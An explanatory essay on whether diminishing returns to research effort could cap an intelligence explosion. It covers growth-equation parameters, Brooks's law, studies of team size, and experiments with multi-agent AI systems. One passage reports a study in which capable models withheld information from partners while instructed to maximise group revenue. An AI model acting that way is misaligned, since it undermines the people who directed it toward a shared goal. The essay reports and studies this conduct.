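# Whether diminishing returns to research effort could cap the pace of an intelligence explosion

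## The argument that research meets rising resistance

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. If the gains come only from algorithms, data and code, while the stock of chips stays the same, this is called a software intelligence explosion. The objection is that research gets harder as it progresses and as more researchers join in. If the difficulty grows faster than the researchers improve, the loop weakens with each turn.

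The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

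That conclusion does not follow from the premise alone. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, but the first design takes one year, the second two years and the third four. Every machine builds a better one, as Good required, but progress slows down. Good did not specify how much improvement a given amount of design work produces, or how that amount changes as the machines get better. Nearly everything written on the question since has been an attempt to do so.

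### Chollet's case from the history of science

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, has argued that the rate must fall. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he wrote that the number of scientists worldwide doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900 and then grew roughly tenfold per 50 years in the twentieth century, yet he judged that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. To explain this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers took turns putting a fixed amount of effort into the most valuable discoveries still available. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

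Chollet read this as an exponential decline, although the values he reports fall by 61% and then by only 21%. His assumption of a finite pool of discoveries matters more because, as he acknowledged, an endless supply would let progress keep pace with effort. He then applied the shrinking returns to an AI that rewrites its own code. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next, but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The sum of these gains converges, so the AI's accumulated knowledge and speed level off, and progress fades towards zero, possibly after an exponential burst at the start. This result follows from the assumption that there is only so much to discover about intelligence. In this model, that limit could lie just above human ability or very far above it.

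Chollet's essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, dated 27 November 2017, makes a broader argument. Nine days later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the explosion thesis, answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet starts by claiming that intelligence does not reside in a single brain. People solve problems with the help of language, books, tools and one another, so civilisation as a whole, rather than any single mind, will build advanced AI. But civilisation has used its tools to build better tools for thousands of years, so on this view recursive self-improvement is already under way, and science may be the closest thing we can observe to a self-improving AI. Chollet says that science has advanced roughly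 linearly, and he refers back to the 2012 essay for the supporting argument.

He gives several reasons why the line does not bend upwards. Improving one part of a system turns some other part into the bottleneck. Communication slows progress, because smarter parts are harder to coordinate. And as knowledge expands, researchers must train for longer and end up working in narrower fields. The communication point also applies to a research field, where the parts are people. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a hundred form 4,950. An AI researcher would be one more component in this system, and the curve would keep its shape. He granted in an interview (AI Podcast, *François Chollet*) that people can accelerate any problem-solving process, but he denies that the acceleration reinforces itself for long.

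### Yudkowsky's reply and the return on reinvestment

Yudkowsky's quickest answer was that world economic output has grown exponentially, not linearly, even though the economy is full of feedback loops and bottlenecks. This is a counterexample to Chollet's general claim about self-improving systems. It is a weaker answer to Chollet's claim about science, where Yudkowsky largely agreed that recent progress looks linear. He blamed human institutions and expected a single unified agent to avoid the problem, but did not argue the point at length.

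He illustrated the effort lost to coordination with a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. MIRI's reply suggests that human groups combine their efforts badly because speech is a slow channel between brains. Humans also lose effort to learning, since every newborn has to start from nothing, whereas software's knowledge can be copied. The match shows how much parallel human effort can go to waste, but not whether a million copies of one AI system would pool their work any better.

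In the same reply, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster and who have computers, but who cannot do new physics or biology experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold, with the rest of the gain lost to slower parts of the process. With processors 1,000 times faster and researchers at normal speed, he put the gain at a factor of five at most. These are only guesses, but they expose a gap in Chollet's argument, because a system can lose 95% of a 1,000-fold speed-up to bottlenecks and still go 50 times faster. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist, so a critic has to show how large they are.

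Four years earlier, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had framed the dispute as one about return on investment, meaning how much new cognitive ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The first pile, in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes.

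Yudkowsky sketched three scenarios on this scale. In the "fizzle", exponentially more computing power produces only linear gains. A system that invests an amount of work w gets back log(w), and after reinvesting that it gets log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the sequence runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, so growth practically stops after one step. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. In the "explosion", k is well above 1 and the system can reinvest its gains at once, without waiting for new chip factories.

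Yudkowsky did not think the historical evidence favored any one of these possibilities. Exponentially more computing power gave chess programs only linear gains in rating. Yet the program Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing speed that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, had needed for roughly 2,700, so better algorithms had contributed a great deal. The number of scientific papers grew exponentially, while the pace of change in the world seemed to him no faster than before. He offered two explanations: social factors dilute the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive, or later science is harder. He suspected the social factors. The two explanations have different consequences for AI, because a workforce of machines might avoid the failings of human institutions but would still face harder science if the easier discoveries had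 already been made.

Yudkowsky also gave an optimistic extrapolation. If human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, then engineers who run on those computers would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. He trusted the direction of this result but not the figure. He argued that the gain would vanish only if chips became much harder to design just as AI systems took over the designing. But chip design could have been getting harder all along, with a growing human workforce making up the difference.

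### Recalcitrance, and Thorstad's case for doubt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put effort and difficulty into one fraction. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, restates it in order to attack it:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one further unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic, and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date, after 18 months in Bostrom's example. Bostrom justified the falling recalcitrance by the historical doubling of computer capacity about every 18 months,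 which he assumed came from roughly constant effort.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the doublings continued only because the industry spent much more on research. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

The effort behind each doubling rose eighteen-fold over those 43 years, but Bostrom's fraction counts effort per unit gained. Doublings every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. That fall is a little less steep than Bostrom assumed, but still steep enough for faster-than-exponential growth if design effort rose in proportion to the transistor count. Thorstad's correction about effort therefore leaves most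 of Bostrom's result intact, and Thorstad's case depends mainly on his other correction, that transistor counts are a poor proxy for intelligence.

Evidence for rising resistance comes from chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential increases in computing power came with only linear gains in performance. But whether these gains show diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, each fixed increase in a player's rating multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, the same machines' progress can be described as either linear or exponential.

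Thorstad's broader case has five parts: sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence; good ideas become harder to find; a single bottleneck can slow the whole process; energy, capital and the laws of physics set limits; and intelligence improves more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The second part is the most relevant here. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught first. On this view, the remaining problems are harder whoever works on them, so replacing human researchers with AI does not help. Thorstad allows one exception, which is that human researchers slow down partly because they must master a growing stock of knowledge, and AI systems are good at that. He adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

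Each cycle makes the next discovery harder, but it also enlarges the workforce looking for it. Most researchers who take the explosion seriously accept that discoveries get harder, and argue about which effect is stronger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs the two effects and finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Chan and colleagues also think the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, though they warn that the data are limited and the models stylised.

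The two camps are also discussing different claims. The hypothesis Thorstad disputes requires sustained growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ten years of AI progress in one year would satisfy the definition that Chan and colleagues use but might fall far short of that hypothesis. Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is therefore stronger against the larger claim.

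### What a cap could mean

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "cap", or from equivalents such as "limit" and "brake". A cap can mean that progress goes no faster than before, even after AI systems take over research. Yudkowsky's fizzle is an example.

A cap can also mean an upper bound on speed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, draws attention to the generation time, the time it takes for one AI system to help build its successor. As long as that time stays above some minimum, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date, however large the improvement per generation. Progress could still become very fast by ordinary standards.

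A cap can also mean a ceiling on the level that AI eventually reaches. Chollet's finite pool of discoveries and Thorstad's physical limits both imply one. Progress could still accelerate sharply before reaching that ceiling. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from that period projected an infinite population by 2026, while the projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. The growth that inspired the earlier model was real, even though the model was wrong about where it would end. Ord applies the same point to AI, arguing that if the plateau lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a hyperbolic curve may describe most of the climb well. MIRI's reply treats "bounded, therefore harmless" as a fallacy, and it is right on this narrow point of logic.

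### Where the diminishing returns come from

The term "diminishing returns" needs the same care because it covers three mechanisms with different remedies. Too many researchers may be working at once and duplicating or obstructing one another's work, in which case a smaller team would immediately get more done per person. The easy discoveries may already have been made, and changing the size of the team would not make the next one easier. Or researchers may lack something else they need, such as computing power for experiments, so that more chips would help but more researchers would not.

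The economist Charles Jones captured the first two of these mechanisms in an equation that he published in 1995 to explain economic growth. In the form that Ord gives, it reads:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which technology, A, improves. In models of AI research, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance. Measuring A this way avoids the dispute over units of intelligence. L is research effort at one time. Jones had human researchers in mind, but in AI research L also includes AI systems that do research and the computing power they use. The constant δ sets how productive a unit of effort is.

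The two exponents are easiest to read as elasticities, meaning the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The stepping-on-toes parameter, λ, is the elasticity of the rate of discovery with respect to research effort. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. If λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate by about 41% (a factor of √2), and a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its rate of discovery.

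The fishing-out parameter, β, describes how the growth rate of A, its percentage increase per year, changes as A rises. Dividing both sides of the equation by A leaves A^(−β) on the right, so with constant effort the growth rate falls by about β% for each 1% rise in A. If β = 1 and a technology grows by 10% a year, the same researchers achieve only 5% a year once A has doubled. They still add the same absolute amount each year, since 5% of 2 equals 10% of 1, so A rises in a straight line. With β between 0 and 1, the yearly addition keeps growing even while the growth rate falls, which is how Thorstad and Bostrom could disagree about whether progress in the same chips had become harder.

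Chollet claims that exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress, which is more pessimistic than Jones's equation allows. In that equation, exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponential growth in A for any λ above zero, though the growth is slow if β is large. Either additional scientists contribute almost nothing, or the "impact" Chollet has in mind behaves more like the logarithm of A than like A itself. If it is the logarithm, his observation is compatible with exponential gains in efficiency.

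Jones's equation has no separate term for a missing input. Adding one requires the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one research input can replace another. When σ is high, a laboratory short of chips can make up for them with more or cleverer researchers, but when σ is below 1, the scarce input limits total research output no matter how much of the other the laboratory adds. Thorstad takes the extreme case from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine-tenths of the steps in a process can become arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole runs at most ten times faster.

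## Why more researchers at once yield less per researcher

The stepping-on-toes parameter, λ, falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work or spend time on communication and management. It also falls when tasks must happen in a fixed order, because extra staff cannot start a step before the previous one ends.

Duplication is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. Ten researchers will test nine or ten different ideas. A hundred will test only about 63, because many will choose the same ideas, and two hundred will test about 87. Doubling the number of researchers from 100 to 200 therefore increases the number of ideas tested by only 37%, as if λ were about 0.45. Real researchers read one another's papers, which reduces the overlap. But they also crowd into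 fashionable topics, and competing companies that keep their failures secret will repeat one another's.

Adding researchers doesn't speed up experiments that must be done in a fixed order. If a project needs ten week-long experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, it takes ten weeks however many people work on it. The extra people can work on other projects in the meantime, so how much this lowers λ depends on how much other useful work there is.

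### Brooks's law

The best-known account of how coordination slows teams is *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. Brooks's law holds that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from people who would otherwise be programming, somebody has to divide up the work again, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification, but a simple model shows how it could hold.

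Suppose that each of n workers loses a share c of working time to every colleague. A worker with n − 1 colleagues has 1 − c(n − 1) of the time left for real work, so the output of the group, counted in full-time workers, is

output = n(1 − c(n − 1))

The table uses c = 0.001, or about two and a half minutes per colleague in a 40-hour week. Its last column gives λ at each size.

| Workers | Time lost to colleagues | Output in full-time workers | λ at this size |
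|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9% | 90 | 0.89 |
| 250 | 24.9% | 188 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 49.9% | 250 | 0.00 |
| 750 | 74.9% | 188 | −1.99 |

Output peaks near 500 workers, who together do the work of about 250. At 1,001 workers, communication takes up all their time and output falls to zero. If communicating with each colleague took a tenth as much time, output would peak near 5,000 workers, who would still spend half their time communicating.

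In this model λ depends on the size of the group, whereas Jones's equation treats it as a constant. An economist who measured λ among groups of about 250 would get 0.67 and would predict that a group of 1,000 produces two and a half times as much as a group of 250. In the model, the group of 1,000 produces only as much as one worker. A value of λ measured at one scale can therefore lead to very wrong predictions at another. This matters for AI because the workforces that people forecast are far larger than any in the historical record.

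Real organisations of 10,000 people escape the peak and get a lot done because most of their members never need to speak to each other. Suppose 10,000 researchers work in teams of ten on separate modules, with one manager for each team, one higher manager for every ten managers, and so on up to a single director. That takes 1,111 managers. Each researcher deals with nine teammates and one manager, and so loses 1% of the working time instead of all of it. The 11,111 people produce as much as 9,900 researchers who lose no time to communication, or 89% of the headcount. An organisation ten times larger needs one more layer of managers, but the figure is still 89%, so communication hardly lowers λ.

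Organising researchers into a hierarchy of teams reduces communication only if the problem divides cleanly. A message between two researchers at opposite ends of the organisation has to pass through eight links, and a discovery in one module that forces changes in all the others brings back much of the communication the hierarchy had removed. A good manager can also prevent duplication by assigning different ideas to different teams, but no management structure shortens a chain of experiments in which each depends on the one before.

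### What studies of teams and fields reveal about λ

There is plenty of evidence that research has become more collaborative, but most of it bears on λ only indirectly. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the equation) studied the longer training and narrower fields that Chollet mentions. He argued that the growth of knowledge causes both and also pushes inventors into teams. In US patent records from 1975 to 1999, he found that inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to switch fields. In an earlier study of 19.9 million papers, Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) found that the average team in science and engineering grew from 1.9 to 3.5 authors over 45 years.

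If a paper that once took two people now takes four, output per researcher has fallen. Jones attributes this to the "burden of knowledge", the accumulated stock of knowledge, which would be just as large if half of today's researchers quit. His mechanism therefore belongs mainly to the fishing-out parameter, β, in the growth equation. An analyst who sees the number of researchers rise while output per researcher falls could easily mistake the effect of this burden for crowding and set λ too low.

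*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, 2019) examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The researchers gave each one a disruption score from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, and low if they cite both. As team size grew from one to 50, average disruption fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. The pattern largely held when the same people worked in teams of different sizes.

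This finding is about team size, whereas λ concerns the size of the whole research effort, which can grow tenfold by adding small teams. The score also measures the kind of contribution a team makes and gives little information about its value. Large teams tended to develop existing ideas, but a long series of refinements to known methods could raise algorithmic efficiency as much as a new idea would.

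*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) addresses the question more directly because it compares whole fields, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less likely to become highly cited or to disrupt earlier work. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too many papers to read rely on well-known ones, so good new ideas go unnoticed. Crowding would then reduce how much each researcher contributes, which would lower λ. But citations measure attention, and nobody knows how closely attention tracks the rate of discovery. Large fields also tend to be mature, so β could account for part of the pattern.

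A sudden influx of researchers is a better test, since the stock of knowledge has little time to change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites two such influxes as suggestive evidence that more researchers produce more research, though the results differed. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) studied the chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States and found that patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the newcomers attracted other inventors to those fields. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) studied the Soviet mathematicians who emigrated after 1992. They found that American mathematicians who worked on the same topics became less productive, and they found no sign that the total output of American mathematics had grown much.

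Taken at face value, the second result implies that λ is close to zero. But American universities did not create jobs to match the influx, so newcomers and incumbents competed for the same ones. The result may reflect a shortage of jobs more than a shortage of mathematics to discover.

### The values that economists and forecasters use

Because the evidence is so indirect, the published values of λ are largely assumptions. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues use 0.75 in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), and Charles Jones and John Williams had earlier given some evidence for a value above 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse also use 0.75. At that value, a hundredfold increase in research effort makes discovery about 30 times faster, and making discovery ten times faster takes about 21.5 times the effort.

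In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which models AI research after full automation, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) set λ at 0.6, lower than Bloom's 0.75, and say they know of no good evidence about it. Their simulations vary the product of λ and the share of software progress that comes from thinking rather than experimental compute. They set that share at 0.5, so their central value for the product is 0.3, and they let the product range from 0.15 to 0.6. This range has to be divided by the share before it can be compared with Bloom's figure. With the share fixed at 0.5, it corresponds to λ between 0.3 and 1.2. Values above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way.

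It is hard to do better because λ and β leave almost the same trace in historical data. When technology grows at a steady rate, the push from a growing workforce exactly offsets the drag from harder discoveries:

λ × growth rate of research effort = β × growth rate of technology

MacAskill and Moorhouse put annual growth at 4% for research effort across the economy and 1.25% for technology. These rates fix the ratio of λ to β at 0.31, but not their separate values. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. A λ of 0.5 would imply a β of about 1.6. All three pairs fit the past century about equally well.

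The effect of a sudden hundredfold rise in research effort depends on λ. With λ = 1, the rate of discovery at first rises a hundredfold too, and with λ = 0.5 it rises tenfold. Human research workforces have mostly grown by a few per cent a year, so there is little historical evidence about jumps as large as AI might bring. Davidson and Houlden account for this ambiguity by sampling the ratio between λ and β from the historical evidence, so a simulation that draws a high λ also gets a correspondingly high β.

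Selection makes the historical estimates even harder to interpret. The most able researchers tend to enter the profession first, so average ability falls as the workforce grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that this decline accounts for about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect. If the estimated λ is 0.75 and selection explains half of the shortfall from 1, the true value is about 0.88. Copies of an AI system are all equally able, so the higher figure would be more relevant for AI.

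### Whether AI workforces would pay the same costs

AI researchers might have other advantages besides constant ability. Copying spares them most of the burden of knowledge, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to be expert in many fields at once. Copies could also communicate by exchanging internal states directly instead of putting them into words. Davidson and Houlden guess that better coordination of this kind could improve on human learning by a factor of 3 to 10.

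The most important difference may be that an AI developer can use its computing power to run researchers faster instead of running more of them. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 copies, each of which thinks 30 times faster. They calculate that the extra copies speed up software progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, with both figures accounting for the drag from limited experimental compute. Faster thinking helps more because the λ penalty applies only to parallel copies. A researcher who thinks twice as fast gets through a chain of reasoning in half the time, without adding colleagues who need briefing or whose work might overlap with theirs. On these values, doubling everyone's thinking speed speeds up progress as much as having 3.2 times as many researchers.

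Identical copies may also make the same errors of judgement. In the field with 100 ideas, human researchers picked at random, but a hundred copies of one system, given the same information, might all judge the same idea to be the most promising. A coordinator can stop them from all testing it by handing out assignments, but cannot so easily correct an error they all share.

Suppose the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The average of n copies' judgements is then only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred copies are equivalent to fewer than five independent judges, and even a million are equivalent to no more than five. This limits what an AI workforce gains by voting or checking its own work, but it applies much less to work that the copies divide among themselves. A developer could lower ρ by mixing different models or training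 copies on different material, but they would then understand each other less easily, which would remove some of the advantage of using copies.

Controlled experiments on groups of AI agents, meaning language models that plan and act over many steps, have so far found large coordination overhead. The most thorough is by researchers at Google and MIT. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. In the first kind of team the agents worked separately, in the second they answered to a coordinator, in the third they debated with one another, and in the fourth they had a coordinator and also debated. Every setup had the same prompts, tools and total allowance of reasoning rounds, so each member of a team got fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

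On average, the teams performed 0.3% worse than the single agents, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 0.631 against 0.349 for a single agent, an improvement of 80.8%, because one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by between 39% and 70%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were immediately available to every agent, and only the third agent did anything useful. On real software problems, which are closer to AI research, the teams did between 2% and 15% worse.

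Some of the drawbacks of human teamwork also appear in these results. The teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes) as the single agents. Kim and colleagues also report a redundancy of 0.41 to 0.50. They describe redundancy in one place as the share of subtasks that more than one agent carried out, and in another as the similarity of the agents' outputs. If the first description is correct, agents duplicated work on 41 to 50 percent of the subtasks.

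The experiment compares parallel work with serial work while keeping total effort about the same, so it does not yield a value for λ, which describes what happens when total effort grows. On the planning task, one agent working through the steps in order did much better than several agents working at once with the same total amount of reasoning. This supports the idea that faster thinking beats more thinkers wherever the steps depend on one another, but in many tasks they do not, as the finance results illustrate.

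Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This is limited evidence that teams will become pointless as models improve, because the benchmarks had fixed tasks. An agent that already solves most of them leaves a team little to add, whereas a research field has no fixed list of tasks to finish. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing between designs, not a universal principle. The teams also never had more than four agents, and the strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available.

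Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger groups with Brooks's law explicitly in mind. They had between 1 and 32 agents build eight web applications, and found that token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents. They did not measure how good the applications were, so this result does not show that eight agents is the peak in Brooks's law. An agent that uses few tokens may be efficient or may have little to do, and total token use rose with every increase in group size.

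Their remedy was to use a coordinator, as human organisations do. It assigned specialised roles and passed results along, so the number of communication links grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents instead of with its square. In a separate test on five applications, this design completed 84% of the required functions, against 51% for MetaGPT, an older multi-agent framework, but it used four times as many tokens. Its lead over Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, was smaller (85.7% to 82.0%), and the coordinated group took longer. The test did not vary the number of agents, so it doesn't show whether the coordinator would keep its advantage in a group of hundreds.

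AI agents can fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by cooperating. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes an experiment that instructed eight widely used models to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The experimenters automated one side of the communication to separate a lack of skill from a lack of cooperation, and found that several capable models withheld information from their partners even though they gained nothing by it. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of the models that lacked skill, and small rewards for sharing helped those that failed to cooperate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

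These failures weaken the assumption that copies of an AI system will work together easily, but they are weaker evidence about λ after full automation. Most of these models had no training in working in large groups, simple changes in protocol made a big difference, and an AI workforce able to do all AI research could presumably also work on its own organisation. Human organisations took a long time to learn how to run projects with thousands of people. No one has yet measured λ for a large group of AI agents doing research, and forecasters have reasons to estimate it both above and below the human figures.

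### When the parallel work runs out

Even a well-organised workforce could become so large that little useful work remains for the next researcher to do in parallel. Assuming a constant λ rules this out. At λ = 0.75, each tenfold increase in effort multiplies the rate of discovery by 5.6, whether the workforce starts at a thousand or at a billion. This matters for MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument because even their conservative scenario has AI research effort growing 10 million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. Their main calculation, which covers technology as a whole, keeps λ constant and assumes that later discoveries get harder. It yields more than 300 years' worth of progress in that decade.

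In a note to that calculation, they try out an alternative that they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. The workforce takes on the most parallelisable tasks first. As it grows, the tasks left over are harder and harder to do side by side, until progress consists mostly of waiting for experiments that have to follow one another. They represent this with a logarithm:

g = θ · ln(S)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort and θ is a constant. The equation leaves out fishing-out, so crowding is the only source of diminishing returns.

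To compare the two models fairly, MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the units of S so that λ equals 0.75 at today's level of effort. In a logarithmic model λ is 1/ln(S), so ln(S) must start at 4/3. Technology currently grows by about 1.5% a year, which makes θ about 0.011. Multiplying effort by 10^7 adds 16.1 to ln(S), for a total of 17.5, and growth rises to 19.6% a year, about 13 times today's rate. The table compares the two models for several increases in effort, ignoring that later discoveries get harder.

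| Research effort compared with today | Growth rate compared with today, λ constant at 0.75 | Growth rate compared with today, logarithmic model | λ at this size, logarithmic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times | 0.28 |
| 1,000 times | 178 times | 6.2 times | 0.12 |
| 10^7 times | 178,000 times | 13 times | 0.06 |

The two models give the same result for today but differ by a factor of more than 10,000 at the end of the projection. A tenfold acceleration requires 21.5 times the present effort with a constant λ and about 160,000 times with the logarithm. MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted to show that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, and the logarithmic model's 13 times the present rate is just enough for that. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" under this model, especially once later discoveries get even harder.

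The logarithm is as much an assumption as the constant λ, and there is no particular reason to believe in it. It does show how much the forecast depends on extrapolation. Any curve that passes through 0.75 today fits the evidence on λ about as well, and the historical record doesn't show which curve to follow across seven orders of magnitude. The logarithm also doesn't cap speed, since it keeps rising with S, though very slowly.

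The model also treats all research effort as extra workers, but AI researchers might be faster as well as more numerous. Suppose the 10^7-fold increase consisted of 10,000 times as many researchers, each thinking 1,000 times faster. In the logarithmic model, the extra researchers alone would make growth about 8 times faster. If research were pure thought, the faster thinking would multiply that by 1,000, because it shortens the steps that have to happen in order. If most of those steps consist of waiting for an experiment to finish, faster thinking would add very little.

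## Why later discoveries take more work

Researchers tend to try the easiest and most promising ideas first, so later researchers choose from a poorer selection. The economist Samuel Kortum modeled this in 1997. In a simple version, each attempt at a discovery is a random draw from a pool of possible techniques, and it succeeds only if it beats the best technique already in use. Suppose the chance of drawing a technique at least A times as good as the original is A^(−k). Once the best technique has reached level A, that is also the chance that any single attempt succeeds. Each success raises A by the same percentage on average, so at constant effort the growth rate falls in proportion to A^(−k), and the fishing-out parameter, β, equals k. Doubling the quality of the best technique halves the chance of success for every later attempt if k is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if k is 3.

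β stays constant only if the pool has this particular shape. If excellent techniques are as rare as they would be under a bell curve, β rises as technology improves, and estimates from the past understate the resistance ahead. New fields that restock the pool would have the opposite effect.

### Research productivity from microchips to medicine

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (this is Charles Jones, of the growth equation). They define

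research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. Clancy's OECD review, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives an example. An industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when scientists earn $20,000, has 1,000 effective researchers. If it spends $80 million in 2000, when they earn $80,000, it still has 1,000. The actual headcount is lower because some of the money buys equipment.

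If λ is 1, research productivity in Jones's equation equals δ · A^(−β), so β can be calculated from how far A rose and how far research productivity fell. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1 for their main estimates. A lower λ would lower β roughly in proportion, leaving the ratio of λ to β about the same.

Moore's law is the cleanest case because the density of transistors on a chip grew at a nearly constant rate. Doubling every two years means continuous growth of about 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers behind those doublings rose 18-fold. With the effort of 1971 set at 1, research productivity was

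- 35% / 1 = 35% in 1971
- 35% / 18 = 1.9% in 2014

On these assumptions, a workforce the size of 1971's would have raised the density of 2014's chips by only 1.9% a year. At that rate, density would have taken 36 years to double, compared with two years originally.

Over those 43 years density doubled 21.5 times, which multiplies it by about 3 million. Since research productivity fell 18-fold,

3,000,000^β = 18, so β = ln(18) / ln(3,000,000) ≈ 0.19

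Each doubling of transistor density raised the research effort needed for the next one by about 14%. The doublings came so quickly that the chip industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years to maintain that rate.

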